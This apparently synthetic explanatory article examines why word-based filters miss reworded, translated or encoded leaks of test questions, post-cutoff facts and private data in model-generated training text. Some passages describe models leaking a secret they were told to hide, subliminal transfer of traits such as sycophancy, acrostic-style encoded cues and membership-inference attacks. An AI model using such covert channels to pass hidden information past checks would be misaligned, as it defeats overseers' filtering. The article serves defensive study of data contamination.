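# Why lexical filters miss semantic leakage in model-generated training data

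## Generated training data, leakage and word filters

Semantic leakage occurs when protected information enters a language model's training data in a form that shares little or no wording with the original. Developers now train many models partly on synthetic text, meaning text written by another model, and this text can carry information they meant to keep out. Synthetic text is cheap to produce and fills gaps where human writing is scarce. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a paper on a Korean-centred reasoning model, gives the shortage of good Korean text as a reason for generating more. The usual safeguard against leakage is a lexical filter, which accepts or rejects a text by its characters or words alone. Such filters run fast, and anyone can check why one rejected a text. But they test only wording, and the same information can be worded in many ways.

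The pipeline starts with a prompt, which often includes a few real examples. A model called the generator answers the prompt thousands of times, a filter discards some of the answers, and a new model, the student, trains on the rest. Leaks arise because the generator has nearly always been given information that the student shouldn't learn. Its training text may include the test the developer will later give the student, or news from after the student's supposed cutoff date. Someone may also have pasted a customer's file into the prompt.

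In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) wanted to train a classifier to sort patents on assistive technology under 64 labels. In their hardest setting, they had only 165 real patents to train it on. So they gave six open models a set of labels and three real patents at a time and asked for new text. Their filter dropped texts that were too short, or too close to a real patent or to one another, and it monitored the output for label names. A classifier that had learned to spot the words "cochlear implants" would score well without learning anything about the technology. Word matching suited this problem because the leak they were worried about consisted of specific words. As a further check, they masked the label names and trained again, and their main classifier kept at least 86% of its gain.

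### What has to stay out

Protected information is whatever must not reach the student. It usually falls into one of four kinds.

Leaked test questions are the most familiar case. If a student model has trained on a benchmark's questions, even reworded ones, its score no longer measures how it handles new problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's open training data for semantic duplicates, items that differ in wording from a test question but teach what is needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

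Facts from after a cutoff date matter to anyone using a model to test forecasting or study the past. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text up to that year. They argue that asking a modern generator to imitate old prose is not enough, even if a filter then removes the modern facts, because the generator's habits of language still reflect the later period.

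Private records, such as medical notes and customer messages, are harder to reason about because a leak need not reproduce any record. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers now treat text as private just because a machine generated it. They describe structural false negatives, in which checks for copies and near-copies find nothing but an attacker can still infer whose records the generator trained on.

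The last kind is a trait of the generator itself, such as a bias or preference. A student can acquire it through subliminal learning, from data that does not mention the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a generator to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A keyword filter removed the texts with dolphin words, but the student trained on the rest still named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a control.

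### The main word filters

A keyword list rejects any text that contains a listed word or phrase. A regular expression rejects text that matches a pattern of characters, which suits strings with a fixed format. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses regular expressions to find access keys and login tokens. It runs them before the generator to keep credentials out of prompts. It discards the whole sample rather than blanking out the key, because the surrounding text would still teach a model what an exposed key looks like.

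An n-gram overlap check looks for a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that models read) that appears in both of two texts. *MiST* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, rejects any training sample that shares even one 13-gram with a test question. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) applies the same rule to synthetic textbooks and acknowledges that it catches only verbatim overlap and cannot rule out a paraphrased leak.

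Near-duplicate hashing, commonly done with MinHash, reduces each text to a short list of numbers. Two texts that share most of their word sequences get mostly the same numbers, so a developer can find near-copies among millions of documents without comparing every pair.

A vocabulary allowlist instead rejects every word it does not expressly permit. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer for their 1913 model only if each word appeared in the historical source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the", with some allowance for inflections and scanning errors. Numerals also had to appear in the source. This is by far the strictest of these filters, and it blocks new names and dates that nobody thought to ban. But permitted words can still combine into a claim that is not in the source.

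### One fact in five sentences

Suppose a student must know nothing from after May of some year, and the central bank cut its interest rate by half a point that June. The developer's keyword list contains "central bank", "interest rate", "rate cut" and "half a point". Each sentence below appears in a generated text that is supposed to date from May or earlier.

| Form | Sentence | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|
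| Verbatim | The central bank cut its interest rate by half a point in June. | Flags it: three phrases match |
| Reworded | Borrowing got cheaper early that summer, after policymakers eased by fifty basis points. | Misses it |
| Translated | Im Juni senkte die Zentralbank ihren Leitzins um einen halben Prozentpunkt. | Misses it |
| Implied by an exact figure | From July, a household with a 200,000 interest-only mortgage should budget for 83.33 less each month. | Misses it |
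| Encoded | Rain again today; expect cold, unsettled times. | Misses it |

The reworded sentence shares only the word "by" with the original. The developer could add "basis points" to the list, but the filter would then also reject a good deal of ordinary financial writing. Adding German terms would catch the third sentence but not translations into other languages. N-gram overlap does no better. The original is thirteen words long, so a 13-gram filter would catch an exact copy but miss a copy with even one word changed.

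Adding words to the filter hardly helps with the mortgage sentence. Half a percent of 200,000 is 1,000 a year, or 83.33 a month, so anyone who does the division can infer both the cut and its size from the figure. A filter that listed 83.33 would miss the same leak for a loan of 300,000, where the saving is 125. The sentence is recognizable as a leak because nobody writing in May had grounds for such an exact figure.

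The first letters of the words in the weather sentence spell RATE CUT. An acrostic is a crude example of an encoded cue, which is information in the choice or order of words rather than in their meaning. This one carries less information than the other four because it leaves out the month and the size of the cut.

The filter also rejects sentences that leak nothing, such as "A central bank sets an interest rate," which is textbook material that was true long before May.

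### Counting hits and misses

Three ratios describe how well a filter does. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 items, of which 100 contain a leak.

| | Leak | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 99 | 129 |
| Passed | 70 | 9,801 | 9,871 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of leaks that the filter flags, is 30 of 100, or 30%. The false-positive rate, the share of clean items that it flags, is 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are leaks, is 30 of 129, or about 23%. Filtering leaves 70 leaks among 9,871 items, reducing contamination from 1% to 0.7%.

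Precision depends heavily on how rare the leaks are. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data they searched are semantic duplicates of test questions. At that rate, the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag about one real leak for every 100 clean items.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured recall far below 30% for published filters, which they ran over duplicates they had already found. The 13-gram rule removed 6.1% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and 0.1% of those for MBPP. Together, all the methods they tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. However, the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed the easy cases. The percentages also cover only the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found with other tools. Nobody knows how many duplicates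 there were in total, and nearly every recall figure for real data has the same limitation.

Developers more often report how much a filter removed, which doesn't measure how much leakage it missed. *MiST* reports removing about 3.8% of candidate samples. Most of those were synthetic texts built around catalogued software vulnerabilities, which sometimes overlapped with test questions about the same identifiers, so some were probably false positives. *MeditronFO* (2026), on a medical model, reports removing 18 of 24,061 synthetic patient cases with a filter that looks for shared 8-grams and then aligns the two texts token by token. This low count could mean that the cases were clean or that their leaks did not share wording with the tests.

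### When the prompt colours the output

The phrase "semantic leakage" already had another meaning. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) coined it in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* to describe irrelevant content in a prompt influencing what a model writes. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They compared each continuation with one from a control prompt without the concept (here, yellow), and counted how often the first was closer in meaning to the concept. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the measure of similarity, and all 13 models tested were above chance.

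The mere presence of a concept in the prompt seems to be enough to cause leakage. Another possible explanation is that the model guesses at a personality, assuming that people who like yellow take yellow jobs. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that explanation by giving the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man.

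Most of this is odd but harmless. It becomes a leak that matters for training data when the concept in the prompt is protected. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word itself never appeared. Yet when a model was shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word, it chose correctly up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With "violin" as the secret, one story featured "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", which a keyword filter for "violin" would pass.

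When told to avoid the whole theme, most models wrote stories so far from the secret that the distance became a clue. Short jokes leaked nothing, and neither did the smallest models. The secrets were single words and the task was mostly fiction, so the leakage rates may not apply to other settings, such as a generator that writes exam questions with the answer key in its prompt. Still, instructions not to use the secret worked badly, which is a fair reason to keep protected material out of the prompt altogether.

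### Leaks that no single sample shows

The filters described so far check one sample at a time, so they cannot detect a leak that Holtzman and West found. When told to hide its secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote mostly about lighthouse keepers, with a lighthouse as the main setting in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, whether the secret was "copper" or "entropy". But when the secret was "lighthouse", the story took place in a hospital waiting room. Nothing in that story is suspicious by itself, and only a reader who has the other 14 can notice that the lighthouse is missing.

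Selecting from existing data can also pass on a trait, even when no new text is written. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that selected 25,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, from an existing dataset of 740,000 pairs. A student trained on them became more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) than one trained on a random selection, so the trait came from the choice of pairs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports something similar for number data. It compared 30,000 outputs from a generator that preferred pandas with outputs from a control. Both sets had the same peaks, and no particular number accounted for the preference.

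In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured the aggregate leak for private records. They trained a generator on private text, had it write a synthetic dataset, and tried to tell from that dataset alone whether a given record had been in the private text. One version of their attack counts word sequences across the whole synthetic dataset and uses those counts to estimate the record's probability. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.71 on film reviews and 0.66 on news articles. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a record that was in the private text above one that was not, so guessing scores 0.5. The advantage over guessing is modest, but it can exist even if no individual synthetic text resembles the record.

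A lexical filter can also count phrases across a dataset. To remove boilerplate, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and synthetic training data, discards any generated document containing a 5-gram that appears in more than 5% of the documents. On a large enough batch of Sonnet's stories, this rule would probably discard many of the stories about lighthouse keepers, several of which open with nearly identical lines, and keep the story set in a hospital waiting room.

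## Writing a word filter and estimating what it can catch

The developer of an n-gram filter has to decide how to clean up the text, what to count as a unit, how long a shared run must be, how many shared runs make a match, and how much text to remove after a match. Many developers choose the length by convention. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI treated a shared 13-gram as contamination in its 2020 GPT-3 paper and a shared run of 50 characters as contamination in its 2023 GPT-4 report. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, and *MiST* both cite GPT-3 for their 13-gram rules.

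### Preparing the text

An exact comparison misses a match when two copies of a sentence differ in capitals, spacing or the encoding of an accent. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) describe how they dealt with this for a pretraining dataset of 346 million documents. They convert variants of the same character to one form, lowercase the text, split it into words and delete very common words such as "the". They clean the test questions and the training documents in the same way, since otherwise even identical texts might not match. They then cut the test questions into 13-grams and discard those that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate, as well as any that occur in a benchmark's own training questions, which a developer may legitimately use.

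Deleting common words lets the filter ignore a change from "of" to "for", but 13 of the remaining words cover 20 or more words of ordinary English, and a change to any of the 13 breaks the match. A good normalizer also reduces variants of numbers and technical terms to one spelling, because Yang and colleagues could avoid matches by writing a large number with spaces instead of commas, or an abbreviation instead of the full term.

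When the filter runs also matters. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a dataset translated into 36 languages, applies its filter to the English source documents before translating them. *Beyond Rephrasing* checks both the documents its generator draws on and the finished textbooks.

### Characters, words or tokens

Words are the easiest unit to explain and to check by eye, but they are harder to count in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and in code, where a line may be mostly symbols. *Beyond Rephrasing* counts each Chinese character as half a word, so its 13-gram corresponds to 26 Chinese characters.

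Tokens work for any language and for code, and the developer already has a tokenizer. However, tokenizers split rare words into several pieces and often count punctuation separately. A run of 13 tokens is therefore usually shorter than a run of 13 words, and one long chemical name can take up much of it. Character runs need no tokenizer, but they have to be long because short runs such as "tion" appear in almost every English text.

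### Choosing n and the threshold

A larger n produces fewer accidental matches, as *Tmax* points out, but misses more altered copies. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) accepted more accidental matches. They flagged any test question that shared a run of 6 to 13 tokens with their synthetic data, which amounts to setting n at 6, since every longer shared run contains shared 6-grams.

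One of their matches paired a question about Germany's government between the wars with a text about an American racing pilot. The two had only the phrase "in the 1920s and early 1930s" in common. Another match was much closer to a real leak. The question asked for the substance "filling the space between the lens and the retina of the eye", and the training text used the same words to define "vitreous". Counting "substance", the shared run is exactly 13 words long, the shortest that a 13-word rule would catch.

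Some protected items are too short to contain a long n-gram. MATH, a mathematics benchmark, includes the nine-word question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" A 13-gram filter run on the question alone would miss even an exact copy. Short items need a smaller n or a separate rule for exact matches.

The threshold raises a similar problem with long documents. A book of 40,000 words has nearly 40,000 places where a 13-gram could match by accident, so it is more likely than a short answer to trigger a rule that acts on a single match. A filter can instead require the matches to cover a minimum share of a text. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for generating training data, uses 5-grams but acts only if the matches cover more than 30% of a test item's tokens.

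| Source | Run length | Enough for a match |
|---|---|---|
| *MiST* | 13-gram | One shared run |
| *Beyond Rephrasing* | 13 words, with Chinese characters counted as half | One shared run |
| Udandarao and colleagues | 6 to 13 tokens | One shared run |
| *MeditronFO* | 8 tokens | One shared run, then a token-by-token alignment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 13 words, after deleting common ones | Three different shared runs, making up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams |
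| *Optimsyn* | 5-gram | Over 30% of the test item's tokens |

The rule that Nguyen and colleagues use can fail on unusually long texts. It requires at least three matches, and the 0.1% threshold raises that number only when a document has more than 3,000 different 13-grams. In a book with 40,000 of them, the filter would need 40 matches. A 50-word test question can produce only 38, so the book could include the whole question word for word and still pass. That may not matter much for a dataset of web pages, but it would be a bad setting for synthetic textbooks.

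### Dropping the passage or the document

*Beyond Rephrasing* discards an entire book if it finds one match. This removed 579 of 686,000 books, at about 40,000 tokens each, which was only 0.07% of the dataset. Discarding the whole book is sensible because a matching passage suggests that the generator's input included the test question, and the next page may work through the answer in different words.

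Cutting out only the matching passage makes more sense when documents are long and most matches are accidental. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. It reports that this slowed the learning of medicine in 1.8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute. But that experiment aimed to weaken a whole subject, and someone trying to remove a single fact has more reason to worry about the surrounding text revealing it. A short synthetic question and answer contains little else worth keeping, so the developer can drop both.

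A developer who only wants a trustworthy score can remove questions from the test instead. Nguyen and colleagues did this to see whether overlap had inflated their results. They removed every MBPP question that shared a 13-gram with the training data, which cut the benchmark from 500 questions to 331, and their model's score stayed at 0.38. This is decent evidence that verbatim overlap didn't inflate the score, but reworded questions would have remained among the 331.

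### How much rewording breaks a match

Suppose a generator rewrites a test question of *L* words and changes each word independently with probability *p*. An n-gram survives only if all *n* of its words do, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The question contains *L* − *n* + 1 overlapping n-grams, so the expected number of survivors is

(*L* − *n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 50-word question has 38 13-grams. The table gives the expected number that survive and the chance that at least one does. For a filter that needs only one match, that chance is its recall on such questions.

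| Probability of changing each word | Expected surviving 13-grams | Chance of at least one 13-gram | Chance of at least one 8-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 41% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 11% | 60% |

The expected number of surviving 13-grams can be misleading. At *p* = 0.2 it is about two per question, yet the filter misses 59% of such questions. Surviving 13-grams cluster because a stretch of 20 unchanged words contains eight of them, so a minority of the questions supply most of the matches.

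The formula also assumes that changes are independent, so it does not account for how they are spaced. A person who rewrites the first half of a 50-word question and copies the second half has changed 25 words but left 13 of the 38 original 13-grams intact. Three evenly spaced changes would destroy all 38. The formula also leaves out changes of word order, which break up runs without replacing any words, and the difficulty of replacing some words, such as names and quantities. It is a rough guide to how quickly recall falls, not an estimate for any particular generator.

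### The duck-egg question

Yang and colleagues print a question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, beside a rewording of it. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Both versions ask for her daily income, which is $18. Most of the matching words are in these phrases:

| Original | Rewording | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day | 2 words |
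| bakes muffins for her friends every day with four | uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily | 4 words |
| market daily for $2 per fresh duck egg | market for $2 per egg | 3 words |
| make every day at the farmers' market | earns at the farmers' market | 4 words |

Of the 52 words in the original, 36 appear in the rewording, but never more than four in a row. A filter that acts on a single shared run would flag the question if *n* were 4 or less, but would find nothing at 5, 8, 10 or 13 words. The longest shared run of characters is 25, counting spaces, which is half of what the GPT-4 rule requires. The 6-token rule might just catch the rewording, because a tokenizer can count the apostrophe and question mark in "at the farmers' market?" separately, which makes six tokens. A coverage rule like the one in *Optimsyn* would let the rewording through even if it used 3-grams, since the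 shared 3-grams cover only 15 of the 52 words, or 29%.

The independence formula overestimates how many 5-grams survive here. The rewording removes about 31% of the original words, and at that rate the formula predicts seven or eight surviving 5-grams. None survive, because the rewording changes something in every clause. If other models paraphrase in the same way, the recall figures in the table above are too high for generated text.

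This limits what a low overlap score can prove. *CHIMERA* (2026), a synthetic dataset for training reasoning, reports no shared 13-grams with two difficult benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and HLE, and concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain its gains. But a dataset full of rewordings like the duck-egg one would also score zero. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) therefore also compares meaning and uses an LLM judge in its checks.

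### Filters that remove too much

Reducing *n* to 4 would catch the duck-egg question, along with any text that contains "at the farmers' market". Reducing it further would eventually delete most of the dataset.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) assembled Russian and English examples to train a small model that detects harmful prompts, and compared each candidate with four test sets. Their first rule used runs of four characters and removed between 92% and 96% of the candidates. They switched to runs of three words, but a strict threshold still removed too many harmless Russian examples, which they had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topics.

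The original rule deleted nearly everything, so the developers relaxed it. At some stages they dropped a candidate only if more than half of it overlapped. At the stage that supplied most of the data, they dropped only exact copies of whole messages of at least 40 characters and marked near-copies for review. An audit after training found that 21.3% of the prompts in one of the four test sets still overlapped with the training data, including 176 substantial verbatim copies. The developers published the audit, so readers can at least discount the affected score.

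Long runs can also match by accident. Yang and colleagues give two algebra questions about different theorems, each offering the choices "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". With the letters A to D, the choices form a shared run of 12 words, long enough to trigger a 10-gram rule. If both records continued with "Answer:", a 13-gram rule would flag them as well. To avoid such matches, the filter can index questions without their answer choices when those choices are a standard set, and ignore a list of other stock phrases.

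### What word filters do well

Despite these failures, a developer should still run a word filter first. It catches long verbatim copies, which do occur, and identifiers with only one written form, such as an account number or the catalogue number of a software vulnerability, which a generator can't paraphrase. The filter is also fast and easy to audit. *Beyond Rephrasing* stores the matching words and the name of the benchmark with each flagged record. *MiST* saves a report for every run with the settings, the number of flagged samples and examples of the matches. A reviewer can use these to decide in a few seconds whether a match indicates a leak.

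Adding words to a keyword list quickly brings diminishing returns. Suppose each keyword appears in 20% of leaks and 0.1% of clean items, independently of the others. Ten keywords would catch 89% of the leaks and flag 1% of the clean items. Ten more would raise recall to 99% and double the false positives to 2%. Real lists do worse because people usually think of the most common terms first, and because a leak written in German avoids all the English keywords at once. An allowlist of words from the source solves the problem of unlisted synonyms, but only for text that can be written with a restricted vocabulary.

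### Keyword lists against trained classifiers

The best measurements of keyword lists come from efforts to keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that knew little about biological threats. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers and to check that each term was relevant by itself. They kept a term only if relevant papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A document matched if it contained two or more of them.

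On test papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Given the number of documents in the test, this implies a false-positive rate of about 53%, although many of the clean documents were biology papers, which are unusually hard to distinguish from the documents the list was meant to catch. On pretraining data, mostly ordinary web pages, the list flagged 8.4% of documents.

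The 98% recall is less impressive than it looks, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a broader test with web documents, where recall was again 98% but precision fell to 44%. They took those web documents from the ones the list had already flagged, so the test could not reveal web pages the list missed, and it made precision look worse than it would on a random sample of pages.

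*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list of terms meant to remove writing about misaligned AI from training data. The terms were chosen to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the data. Because those examples guided the choice of terms, perfect recall on them is not an estimate of recall on new examples. Ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, so the list also removed a lot of harmless material.

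A trained classifier can correct some of these mistakes. For the last part of their training data, O'Brien and colleagues passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Average scores on biothreat-related questions were 29.9% with the list alone and 30.4% with the classifier added, against 39.7% without any filtering. On general knowledge, the model scored 55.5% with the list alone and 57.9% with the classifier added. So the classifier mainly kept useful text that the list would have removed. It could not catch leaks that the list had missed, because it received only flagged documents.

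In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a small trained classifier alongside a list of names associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 on synthetic test documents. The researchers did not score the list because it covered only some of the harms. Letting either one flag a document did not give consistently better results than using the classifier alone. They suggest that the classifier was already finding much of what the list would have caught.

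These lists are used to detect topics, which is much easier than detecting a single fact. A virology paper might contain 20 listed terms. If a rewrite replaced each term independently with probability one half, the chance that fewer than two remained, allowing the paper to pass the filter, would be about 1 in 50,000. Under the same rewrite, a sentence with only two listed terms would pass three times out of four.

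## Checking for reworded and translated test questions

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from training on test questions that a word filter misses. They used a language model to reword benchmark questions, trained Llama 2 13B on the rewordings, and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. A 10-gram filter flagged none of the rewordings they tried it on.

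The researchers had partly guaranteed that last result. They replaced any rewording that an overlap check caught, so the filter was tested only on rewordings that had already passed a similar check. The model's exposure was also extreme, since it trained on the whole test and, for MMLU, went through it 16 times. The experiment shows that a model can learn the answers from reworded questions, but it doesn't show how often rewordings turn up by accident or how much a few of them affect a score, which a developer also needs to know.

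Yang and colleagues searched existing datasets for reworded test questions, including CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding exercises written by a GPT-3.5 model. For each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark, they found the most similar exercise and used GPT-4 to check whether the two were the same. GPT-4 classified 21 pairs as the same. These matches put 12.8% of the benchmark, and so that share of a HumanEval score, in doubt, but a developer could remove them by discarding only about 0.1% of the dataset.

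One of the 21 exercises asks for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Many programming courses include that exercise, so the generator could have produced it even if HumanEval wasn't in its training data. The exercise affects the student's score the same way wherever it came from.

### What counts as a duplicate

Yang and colleagues also found a pair of questions in GSM8K that they did not know how to classify. In the test question, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training question, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's ages now. The answers are 50 and 47, so a model that memorized the training answer would get the test question wrong unless it had also learned the method.

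Spiesberger and colleagues settle such cases with a functional definition: a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. By that standard, Diane's question duplicates Emil's. The relation runs in one direction only. An exercise in finding every element two lists share duplicates a test question about whether they share any, but not the other way round.

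This definition covers much more than rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs they found by form:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
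| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four rows, about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, are rewordings or translations in the ordinary sense. The most common form by far is a different problem that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive elements in a list of integers. If you replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, the second program solves the first problem, though a teacher would probably consider working on the second problem good practice rather than cheating.

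### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it, but Olmo 3's data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues took a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector and compared it with every question in four benchmarks. The embedding took about two days on eight H100 GPUs.

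For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they then took 100 candidates from each of five datasets, drawn from the most similar 0.1% of texts, and had an LLM judge decide which were duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge accepted. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

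The other two benchmarks gave very different results. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, which contains long murder mysteries for a model to solve. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning stage. They didn't need a paraphrase detector to find these copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

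*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar accident. Of its 450 original logic questions, 175 shared a 13-gram with the training data because both came from the same pool of problems. The script that built the dataset checked the other sources but skipped this pool because it was assumed to contain only test material. Removing the contaminated questions changed individual scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. A developer should therefore run the word filter on every source, including those believed to be safe, before spending money to find paraphrases.

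### How far to trust the judge

The prevalence figures depend on the judge, so Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and had the judge label each pair ten times. The judge accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent or nearly identical. It did worse when the training item was the more general problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

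They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. But the claim that every MBPP problem has *at least one* duplicate is unusually sensitive to false positives, because one mistake among hundreds of candidates is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If a judge accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, independently of each other, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time. The recheck by a stronger model should remove many of these mistakes.

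The results for the single most similar match are more reliable, since the judge has far fewer chances to be wrong. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their top match, so false positives can't explain much of the MBPP result. For CodeForces, only 28.4% did, and the rest of the 75.9% had duplicates only further down the list. The judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but there were only 23 of them.

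The judge also compared only the tasks, not their solutions. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its listed duplicate is a C function that gets the volume wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers. A student that reproduced this function would fail the test question.

### What published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates, and the table shows the share of duplicate pairs that each one removed.

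| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4 rule: 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 rule: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

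No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The low figures for MBPP are expected, since very few of its duplicates are close to verbatim. The code-embedding result is more surprising, because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning. A threshold of 0.8 was evidently far too strict for that model. In the main search, which used a different embedding model, duplicates were almost absent below a similarity of 0.35 and made up 60–85% of the sampled pairs above 0.8. Between those values, using a threshold alone would misclassify many pairs.

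They also trained smaller models to imitate the judge. The MBPP model found 89% of the duplicates in a held-out sample and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. That is accurate enough for checking a shortlist, but in a whole dataset, where duplicates are rare, the model would raise about 20 false alarms for each duplicate it found.

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases. Eight described only word matching, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5, mentioned a semantic check but gave no details. A newer paper, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, describes a pipeline that shortlists similar pairs and then has an LLM judge each one. The pipeline removed 20,671 items. These made up only about 0.09% of the post-training data, but they matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

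Other developers still rely on word matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes an 8-gram filter that gives rare phrases more weight, and acknowledges that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. The filter found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

To measure how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, the *seen* half, and tested it on the original questions from both. If the model just memorized answers, its score would rise only on the seen half.

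They also tested on a control benchmark, a different test in a related area, to see whether any improvement carried over. As a second comparison, they trained on items from Olmo's data that were as similar as possible to the test questions without duplicating them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several versions.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
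|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

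Training on duplicates of half the MuSR questions raised scores by about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, exact copies mostly raised scores on the copied questions, while semantic duplicates raised them about equally on both halves. Training on questions that were similar but not duplicates made little difference on either benchmark.

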